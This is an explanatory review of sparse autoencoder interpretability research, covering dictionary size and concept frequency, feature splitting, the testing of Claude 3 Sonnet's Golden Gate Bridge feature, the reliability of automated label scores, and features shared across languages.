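Totals across layers count some concepts several times, because the residual stream carries information forward and SAEs at neighbouring layers can each learn a feature for the same concept. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they had to filter out features from different layers that meant nearly the same thing. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar effect when they traced a small model's computation on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".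 With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had their own features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They chose concepts named by a single word with few other meanings, and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often in that text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely usually had none.

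In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That is roughly one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the middle one and one per 11.7 million for the largest. If the rule carries over to other models, the 50% point would be about one mention per 15 million tokens for the largest GPT-4 dictionary and about one per 131,000 for the largest Llama-3.1-8B dictionaries.

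The researchers suggest a possible link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N live features covered the N most common concepts, the rarest one it covered would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. In real dictionaries there is no such sharp cutoff, and a concept's chance of having a feature rises gradually with its frequency. The word counts are imperfect, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. And because the SAEs' training text was so similar to the model's own, the test can't show whether a concept lacks a feature because the SAE rarely saw it or because the model never learned to represent it well.

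By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. If 65% of the features were again dead, the full dictionary would need nearly 3 billion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so each feature needs 4,096 encoder weights and another 4,096 for its direction. Even a billion features would therefore need about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the language model itself has. The SAE would also need far more training text, because the concept would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 SAE.

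The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for features matching a concept, they gave the model a prompt about it, took the five most active features on the last token and used the model to describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions picked out the concept. The standard was fairly lenient. For the physicist Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, while "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not. The search could have missed features that ranked sixth or lower, but the dictionary clearly lacks features for much of what the model can recall.

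A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because several features can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example that a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state could together identify New York City. Similarly, features for London, local government and a part of the city might identify a rarely mentioned London borough. Someone searching for a single feature for that borough would not find one.

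Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries probably contain orders of magnitude fewer features than that one layer does. They write that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

### What the reconstructions leave out

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This figure doesn't measure the share of concepts they miss, because some of the error comes from shrinkage, which makes features that are present too weak, and some may be noise.

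Rare concepts hardly affect the share of variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens and accounts for a tenth of the variance on the tokens where it appears. Leaving it out raises the unexplained share by one part in 10 billion, so a dictionary could miss thousands of such concepts without any visible change. But a billion of them would together account for 10% of the variance.

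The error can also look small or large depending on the comparison. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their largest dictionary and measured how much worse the model predicted text. When they compared this damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, a common method, the dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But setting the layer to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers therefore also estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions, and found that it was about 10% of what GPT-4 itself took.

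Reconstructions are worse for text unlike the SAE's training data. Lieberum and colleagues compared several kinds of text and found the least damage on mathematics exercises, which are very formulaic, and the most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect that the SAEs were trained on too little text in languages other than English. In a test by He and colleagues, SAEs trained on 1,024-token passages had about 12% more error near the end of 8,192-token passages.

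Unusual text can matter for safety. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capital letters. On the scrambled words, almost everything in their trace was reconstruction error instead of recognisable features, so they could not tell why the model refused.

### Feature splitting and the search for basic units

A larger dictionary can cover more concepts or divide the same ones more finely, which is called feature splitting. For example, the San Francisco feature split into two features and then eleven as the dictionaries grew. The new features point in similar directions to the old one. The larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake features near San Francisco, and the smallest dictionary has no counterpart to them in that area.

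New concepts are often hard to tell from combinations of old ones. Lieberum et al. warn that large SAEs may use their extra features for common combinations, like "red triangle". He et al. offer a counterexample from Llama-3.1-8B. Their larger dictionary has a feature that activates only on Brexit, while the closest one in the smaller dictionary covers historical movements in general. They conclude that the Brexit feature is new. However, they compared it only with individual features in the smaller dictionary, so several of those, perhaps for Britain, the European Union and referendums, could still add up to the Brexit direction.

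Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They argue that SAEs don't produce a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

One test of completeness, called stitching, inserted features from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others could only replace features that it already had. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and since new features keep appearing as SAEs grow, there is little reason to think that the largest one is complete.

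One way to test whether the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be broken down is to train a second SAE on their directions. This "meta-SAE" approximates each direction by combining a few more basic ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. The parts found this way often matched features that a smaller SAE had learned directly from the language model.

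Feature absorption would produce some of these results, since a meta-SAE could separate the "starts with S" part from the "short" feature. But splitting a direction doesn't show that the language model uses the parts separately. The Einstein direction might share a component with other scientists' directions because later layers process them similarly in some respects, while other parts of the model still use "Einstein" as a single unit. Settling this would take experiments that change the parts one at a time.

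Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units with other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. For example, one San Francisco feature may be enough to find travel writing about the city, but a study of how the model distinguishes the city's neighbourhoods would need finer features.

The number of features in a dictionary is not an estimate of how many concepts the model has. In an extreme example from Gao and colleagues, an SAE with unlimited features could give every possible activation vector its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature. We would learn nothing from those features about how the model organises its concepts. Estimates of the true number are therefore vague. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that a language model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features.

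### Searching the catalogues

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers need ways to search them. Neuronpedia, a widely used public website, hosts many open dictionaries. On its *Gemma-3-12B* page, users can search written explanations of the features, enter a text to see which features it activates, or look up a feature by number.

The results of searching explanations depend on how accurate the explanations are. A language model usually writes them after reading examples that strongly activate the feature. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores well on one automatic test because the feature's examples all contain the word, but most uses of "stop" don't activate the feature. Entering a text avoids this problem, but it returns every feature active on that text, which may include features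 for punctuation, grammar and anything else the text mentions. With either method, failing to find a concept doesn't prove that it is missing, since it may be spread over several features or its feature may have a misleading explanation.

Both methods also require users to know roughly what they are looking for. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing features without a particular concept in mind. They tried it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, they had GPT-5 mini write a short explanation based on the 16 passages that activated it most strongly. They then converted the explanations into vectors and arranged them on a map with several levels of detail. The top level shows representative features, and choosing one opens the features around it. One representative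 feature led to 20 features for symbols and markers, in separate clusters for programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

The map groups features with similar explanations, whether or not they ever activate together. Many of the explanations are very alike. For example, at least four features have explanations about decorative symbols, such as arrows and bullets, that mark menus and lists. These features might be near-duplicates, or they might respond to different things that the explanations fail to distinguish. To find out, a researcher would have to compare where each one activates in the text.

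## How the Golden Gate Bridge feature was tested

Training produces features without labels. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it after what those passages have in common, so the label is a hypothesis. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 34 million features. Its identifier is 34M/31164353.

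The Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, shows five of the 20 passages that activate this feature most strongly. All five contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so they fit several labels for the feature, including the bridge itself, the English phrase and San Francisco landmarks in general.

Templeton and colleagues tried to show that the feature is specific, meaning that when it is active, the bridge is reliably present in the text. They also tried to show that it influences the model's behaviour, meaning that changing its activation changes the output in a way that fits the label.

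Neither claim covers sensitivity, the share of passages about the bridge in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 100 passages, and 90 of them are about the bridge. Its specificity is 90% (statisticians would call this precision). If the collection contains 300 passages about the bridge, the feature is active in only 90 of them, so its sensitivity is 30%.

The researchers picked this feature and three others because their meanings seemed straightforward, so good results for these four are weak evidence about a typical feature.

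### Scoring the text that activates the feature

For a feature that responds to Arabic script, researchers can check specificity by counting characters. A topic like the bridge allows no such count, so Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, the label and passages with the activating text highlighted. It scored each passage on this scale:

| Score | How the label relates to the passage |
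|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to text far from the highlighted part |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 activations of the bridge feature, drawn from the dictionary's training text, and the researchers checked some of the scores by hand. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge. Weaker activations scored lower and included references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

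Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for this drift. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature may respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. Training may have separated the features imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions may interfere with one another. The label could also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations.

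The scores are compatible with both explanations. Drift towards nearby landmarks could occur because they are part of the feature's meaning or because of interference. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions to the bridge feature, so they would interfere with it more than unrelated features would.

The researchers also found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error, which suggests that some of the weakest activity is noise.

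### Most activations are weak

Robert_AIZI objected to the feature's name in a 2024 post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". He estimated by eye from the published chart that at least 90% of the feature's activations, and perhaps 99%, are weak ones that mostly have nothing to do with the bridge, even by the researchers' own scoring.

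Templeton and colleagues had already given the partial answer that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. An activation at 50% of the maximum adds a vector ten times as long as one at 5%.

How much this helps depends on how lopsided the split is. Suppose the weak activations are all at 5% of the maximum and the strong ones are all at 60%:

| Strong activations, as a share of the count | Share of total activation | Share of total squared length added |
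|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 94% |
| 1% | 11% | 59% |

Counting activations greatly exaggerates the importance of the weak activations if the split is 90–10, but if it is 99–1, they make up most of the total activation and the reply is much less convincing. Robert_AIZI's estimate covers both splits.

The length of the added vector also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly each feature was active on two prompts with how much ablating it changed the answer, and found a correlation of only 0.12. They compared different features, so the result doesn't contradict a claim about strong and weak activations of the same feature. A direct test of that claim would set only the bridge feature's weak activations to zero and measure how the model's predictions change.

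Weak activations can be informative even when most of them are not about the bridge. Suppose the bridge comes up on one token in a million, and 5% of the feature's weak activations are about it. Seeing a weak activation then raises the probability that the text is about the bridge from one in a million to one in 20.

The objection matters most for monitoring. Robert_AIZI gives the example of shutting down an AI system when its "code error" feature activates too often. If most of the activations have nothing to do with code errors, there will be many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them but also miss some real errors. The weak activations hardly matter for steering, because the researcher chooses the feature's value.

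### How often the feature misses the bridge

To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts about the bridge that aren't skewed towards those the feature already detects. Searching for "Golden Gate Bridge" would miss a passage about orange towers in the fog, and a language model asked to write examples might produce only obvious ones. The feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would stay inactive on many texts that fit the label. Templeton and colleagues said these problems made sensitivity harder to quantify, and they ran only a basic check.

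The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every sentence, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. This is strong evidence that the feature doesn't represent only the English phrase. But an encyclopaedia article's first sentence names and defines its subject, so it is about the easiest case possible. A few such sentences can't show how often the feature misses a passing mention of the bridge.

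The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on activations from text. They chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so the examples show that the feature can respond to pictures of the bridge, but not how often it does, or how often it responds to pictures of other suspension bridges.

Robert_AIZI proposed testing the feature by finding every occurrence of the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" in a large body of text and plotting the feature's activation on each. These are easy cases, so a low detection rate would reveal a serious weakness, but a high rate wouldn't show how well the feature detects descriptions of the bridge that don't name it.

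In July 2024, Turner, Jermyn and Batson, who had worked on the original study, published a larger sensitivity test on the Transformer Circuits Thread. For each of the four highlighted concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate each one's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. They then checked whether the matching feature was active anywhere in the most relevant snippets. Because the text already existed, Claude only had to recognise the concept and did not have to imagine all the ways it might come up.

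For the bridge, this produced too few snippets to analyse. The sample has about 20 million tokens, so a concept that comes up once per million tokens would appear only about 20 times.

The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, were inactive in most of the snippets about their concepts. The brain sciences feature was inactive in a passage that Claude had rated 10 out of 10, about what stops nerve fibres growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature was inactive in a passage about the Angkor Wat temple complex.

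Each of the three features was still among the most sensitive 10% for its concept, but others were more sensitive. A feature for the history of tourist attractions was active in every snippet rated at least 9 for that concept. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, which aren't always about the brain.

The researchers also checked which other features were active where a highlighted feature was not. For brain sciences, they found another feature that tends to activate near the word "brain", often where the original one is inactive. So when one feature has low sensitivity to a concept, other features in the dictionary may still cover some of the cases it misses. However, the researchers couldn't find a set of interpretable features that accounted for every clear example.

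Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found much higher sensitivity with a different test. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without any label, and asked it to write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million.

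These results are compatible with the follow-up by Turner and colleagues, which tested whether features respond to everything their labels cover. Tian and colleagues tested whether features respond to more text like their own examples. If the feature labelled "brain sciences" actually represents discussions of neuroscience books and courses, it could respond reliably to text like its examples but miss much of what its label covers. Tian and colleagues also found that adding automatically written labels to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

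A feature can still fail to respond to text that looks just like its examples. From a dictionary of about a million features, Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a common automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages like their examples, and 23 to at most a fifth.

People checked whether the new passages were suitable by comparing some that had failed to activate their features with the original examples. They rated 79% of these passages "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of real passages that did activate the features.

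These figures cover only fairly common features. Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. They also excluded features that often stopped activating when the passage was shortened. Together, these rules removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature dictionaries.

### Tests with near misses

The evidence for the bridge feature comes mostly from clear examples. Pairs of closely matched sentences would show more precisely where the feature stops responding. For example, one sentence might describe the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, while the other describes a similar bridge in Lisbon.

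Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test on a feature for errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so the researchers could rule out "typos" as a label. It also responded to division by zero, which ruled out "typos in code".

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) turned this idea into an automatic test. A language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers pick features active on only one of the two sentences. Another model then gets examples of what activates each feature and has to guess which sentence activated it. A random guess would be right half the time.

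The researchers introduced the test because the active features often differed between two sentences for no apparent reason. A "flower" feature might be active on a description of one flower but not another. Such a feature either represents something narrower than flowers or doesn't match any concept people would recognise.

### Clamping the feature

To test influence on behaviour, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping features, or holding their activations at a chosen value. They replaced the feature's activation f with a value c in the reconstruction x̂ of the activation vector x, and left the reconstruction error e unchanged. If d is the feature's direction, with length 1, the new vector is

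x̂ + (c − f)d + e = x + (c − f)d

The dictionary's reconstruction error therefore doesn't distort the rest of the vector. In a conversation unrelated to the bridge, f is usually zero, so clamping adds the same vector, cd, to every token.

The researchers clamped the feature at ten times the highest activation they had seen in the dictionary's training text. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, when the model was asked about its physical form, it normally answered that it was an AI and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

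This behaviour is meaningful evidence for the label, because the researchers had based the label only on text that activates the feature. When they clamped the feature in conversations where it was inactive, the model could have produced something unrelated to bridges. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum activation also made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

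Anthropic's announcement concludes that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. As with other steering experiments, clamping the feature supports a narrower claim, that pushing the activations far enough along the feature's direction makes the model talk about the bridge. Ablating the feature while the model answers a question about the bridge would test more directly what the feature normally does.

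Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to clamp a feature to a value outside its normal range to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, and clamping changes only one. When they clamped a feature to around 100 times its maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

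The researchers also compared clamping with a simpler way to find a steering direction: subtracting the average activations on a few texts without a concept from the average on a few texts with it. In seven cases where clamping a feature had already worked, the simpler method worked about as well in two and failed to steer the model usefully in five. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was not among the seven. Choosing cases where clamping had already worked favoured clamping, and the researchers note that the simpler method might do as well with more examples.

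### Golden Gate Claude

In the same week as the study, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature amplified, to the public for 24 hours. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison described asking for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which the model said suited the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

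The demonstration changed only the model's activations, not its weights. Anthropic didn't give the model hidden instructions to pretend to be a bridge or train it further on text about bridges. Anthropic calls the change precise and surgical, which fairly describes the intervention because it altered one feature by a known amount. The effects were much broader, and the model brought up the bridge in its answers to most questions.

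Outsiders could easily check the result because the model was open to public use, but the examples are anecdotes. They don't show how often the bridge came up, how much worse the answers became or how many other features would work as well. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to produce the same effect with the Eiffel Tower in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and warns that this is harder than it might seem.

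### Automated labels and their scores

Researchers can't study millions of features as closely as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so a language model writes the labels for most features. To score a label, a language model uses only that label to predict the feature's activity on passages that weren't given to the labelling model. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score. Tian and colleagues recount that researchers first proposed this method for neurons in 2023 and that it later became standard for features.

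In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

In detection, the scoring model only has to judge from the label whether a passage activates the feature. Researchers usually test the label on the passages that activate the feature most and on random passages that don't activate it. They often report the probability that the scoring model ranks an activating passage above a random one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

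SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of passages that the scoring model classifies correctly. How good a score is depends on how many of the passages activate the feature. If 80% of them don't, a model that always answers "inactive" scores 0.8.

Templeton and colleagues used automated scoring to compare 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron and predicted its activations. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features.

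A poor label can get a high detection score. If someone labelled the bridge feature "San Francisco", the label would still separate the passages that activate the feature most strongly from random text, because random text rarely mentions the city. A test that uses only the strongest examples also doesn't measure how well the label fits weak activations, so a label can score well even if Robert_AIZI's objection is correct.

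The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the tests. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* when they scored the same features repeatedly, changing one choice at a time. They used two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring methods. Two of the methods are described above. The other two are fuzzing, which tests whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature, and purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only on the labelled concept.

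They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

| Scoring method | New random draw of example passages | Reworded label |
|---|---|---|
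| Simulation | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording the label made little or moderate difference, except in fuzzing, but drawing new example passages changed the scores almost completely. In simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as random selections would, or less. A researcher who picks the most interpretable features from one set of scores may therefore be choosing almost at random.

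Averages across many features are more stable. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of text. But the differences researchers want to measure are often small. The choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on the same model, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A small advantage for one design may therefore reflect that choice.

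These results cover one layer in each model and only one scoring model, Gemini Flash. Consistency can also be low when individual scores are only slightly noisy, because a little noise can reorder a sample of features that are all about equally easy to label.

The bridge feature's scores should depend less on which examples were sampled, because they come from about 1,000 activations. If half of a feature's activations fit its label, the standard error of an estimate is about 16 percentage points with ten independent examples and about 1.6 points with 1,000. However, more examples would not correct a systematic mistake by Claude 3 Opus.

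Even a reliable score may not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many cases, these autoencoders scored similarly to those for the trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so a sparse autoencoder can learn features for single words that are easy to label.

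The checks in other languages and on images are therefore more informative about the bridge feature than a high score on English text would be. Nothing would lead a network with random weights to represent the bridge's Greek name, its Korean name and a photograph of it with the same direction.

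## Testing features across languages and between text and images

Templeton and colleagues describe many Claude 3 Sonnet features as responding to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. Their evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature was a few sentences in other languages and some hand-picked photographs. A fuller test has to compare responses across languages and media under matched conditions.

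To show that English and French share a feature for bridges, a researcher has to find that the same feature in the same dictionary activates on passages in both languages, not two features with similar labels. The passages must express the same concept, so they are usually translations of each other. The feature should also activate about equally strongly in both languages, because a threshold chosen on English text could miss a weaker French activation. Finally, changing the feature should have the same effect in both languages. For example, if ablating it makes the model worse at answering English questions about bridges, it should also make the model worse at answering French ones.

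### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose researchers test a bridge feature on 2,000 inputs, half of which involve a bridge. The results below are invented.

| Input | Active when a bridge is present | Active when no bridge is present | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 760 of 800 | 40 of 800 | 95% | 95% |
| French text | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
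| Swahili text | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 83% | 20% |
| Photographs | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% | 80% |
| All inputs | 900 of 1,000 | 62 of 1,000 | 94% | 90% |

The feature is inactive on 80% of the Swahili passages about bridges, but the bottom row looks excellent because most of the inputs are English. Specificity doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is measured only on passages where the feature is active.

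Specificity also depends on how common the concept is in the test. The feature is active on 5% of the English passages that don't involve a bridge. If 1% of passages involved a bridge, instead of half, its specificity in English would fall from 95% to 16% without any change in the feature itself. Comparisons between languages therefore need the same share of passages that involve the concept in each language.

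### Overlap between translated passages

Testing one concept at a time is slow. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead compared all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features at once. They took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated:

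overlap = features active in both versions ÷ features active in at least one version

Suppose an English paragraph activates 200 features and its French translation activates 180, with 95 in common. Together they activate 285 different features, so the overlap is 95/285, or 33%. Some features, such as those for punctuation, would be active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If two unrelated paragraphs also activated 200 and 180 features but shared 38, their overlap would be 38/342, or 11%.

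In Claude 3.5 Haiku, translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were much more specific to one language. A smaller model had less overlap, especially between Chinese and the other two languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model. However, each model needs its own dictionary, so differences between the dictionaries could explain some of this gap.

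The comparison with unrelated paragraphs doesn't correct for tokens that appear in both a text and its translation. A translation usually keeps the original's numbers, and a French translation also keeps most names. Features for those tokens would count as shared even if the model represented everything else separately in each language. The overlap between English and Chinese is stronger evidence of shared concepts, because the two languages have few tokens in common.

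When Anthropic's researchers returned to these results in September 2025, they noticed that longer passages also have higher overlap. This could happen by chance. If a feature has a 10% chance of being active in any sentence, whatever the sentence means, its expected overlap is 5% for single sentences but 48% for passages of ten sentences. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

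To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, although they weren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results support the second explanation, but they don't show how much of the original rise in overlap with length came from chance.

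### The opposite of "small"

Overlap shows that features are active in several languages, but not that the model uses them the same way in each. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it does by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced which features influenced the answer and found three main groups: features for the idea of an opposite, features for small size, and features that track the language of the prompt.

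The researchers found 27 features in the parts that seemed common to all languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every prompt. These figures don't measure how much the model shares across languages overall, because the researchers had already selected features that looked multilingual.

They then changed each part separately:

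| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language of the prompt | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The first two replacements are strong evidence that the languages share features, because features taken from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. For the synonym replacement, the researchers set the features to six times their normal activation, well outside the usual range. The output began to change at about four times normal activation in all three languages, so the English features were roughly as effective in French and Chinese as in English.

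However, the features for largeness had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French and Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional features specific to one word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model's representation is multilingual, with English as the default output.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

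Researchers can also test for sharing without a dictionary by copying activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In one run the model translated the German word for "book" into Italian, and in the other it translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

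| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle rows, the copied vector changed the output language but not the concept. To change the concept alone, the researchers copied the vectors from the word being translated instead of from the end of the prompt. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book".

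Two explanations still fitted these results. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might represent "book in German" as one unit and have a separate way to translate between each pair of languages. If the concept is separate, one can write the activation vector for a word as a sum:

vector for "book" in German = book + German

If a model represents a concept separately from its language, averaging the vectors for "book" in five languages should keep the "book" part intact and blend the language parts, whereas if the two are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. Dumas and colleagues averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the model became more likely to give the correct Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement came from combining languages, not from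 having more examples. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. However, the words were mostly simple, and the study didn't include concepts that have a single word in one language but not in others.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, followed whole sentences through the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last token's vector from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they also copied vectors from other sentences.

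When the successful run had English as its target, copying its vector at layer 16 switched the output to English, and a vector from another sentence worked just as well. The content of the sentence began to matter at layer 17. On a four-choice reading test, copying the vector for the same passage at that layer raised accuracy to 71%, while a vector from another passage left it at about 26%, close to chance. When the target was a language other than English, the switch mostly happened at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, though at different layers and less sharply in Llama.

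Copying the whole vector put 76–97% of outputs into English, but adding or removing a few sparse language features left the figure at 0–5%, the same as with no change. The dictionary was accurate overall, with a relative reconstruction error of only 4–10%. But at layers 15 and 16, its 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that caused the switch. A model can therefore use a language signal that its dictionary doesn't capture well.

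### Features for a single language

Some features are useful because they are not shared. To find them, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measured how unevenly each feature's activity is spread over 15 languages. For each language k, they calculated pₖ, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Dividing each share by the total over all languages gives proportions qₖ that add up to 1. The entropy of these proportions is:

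H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₁₅ ln q₁₅)

The entropy is 0 if the feature is active in only one language, and ln 15 (about 2.71) if it is equally active in all 15. With three languages, a feature active on 30% of Thai tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other two has proportions of 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06. Its entropy is 0.44, compared with a maximum of 1.10.

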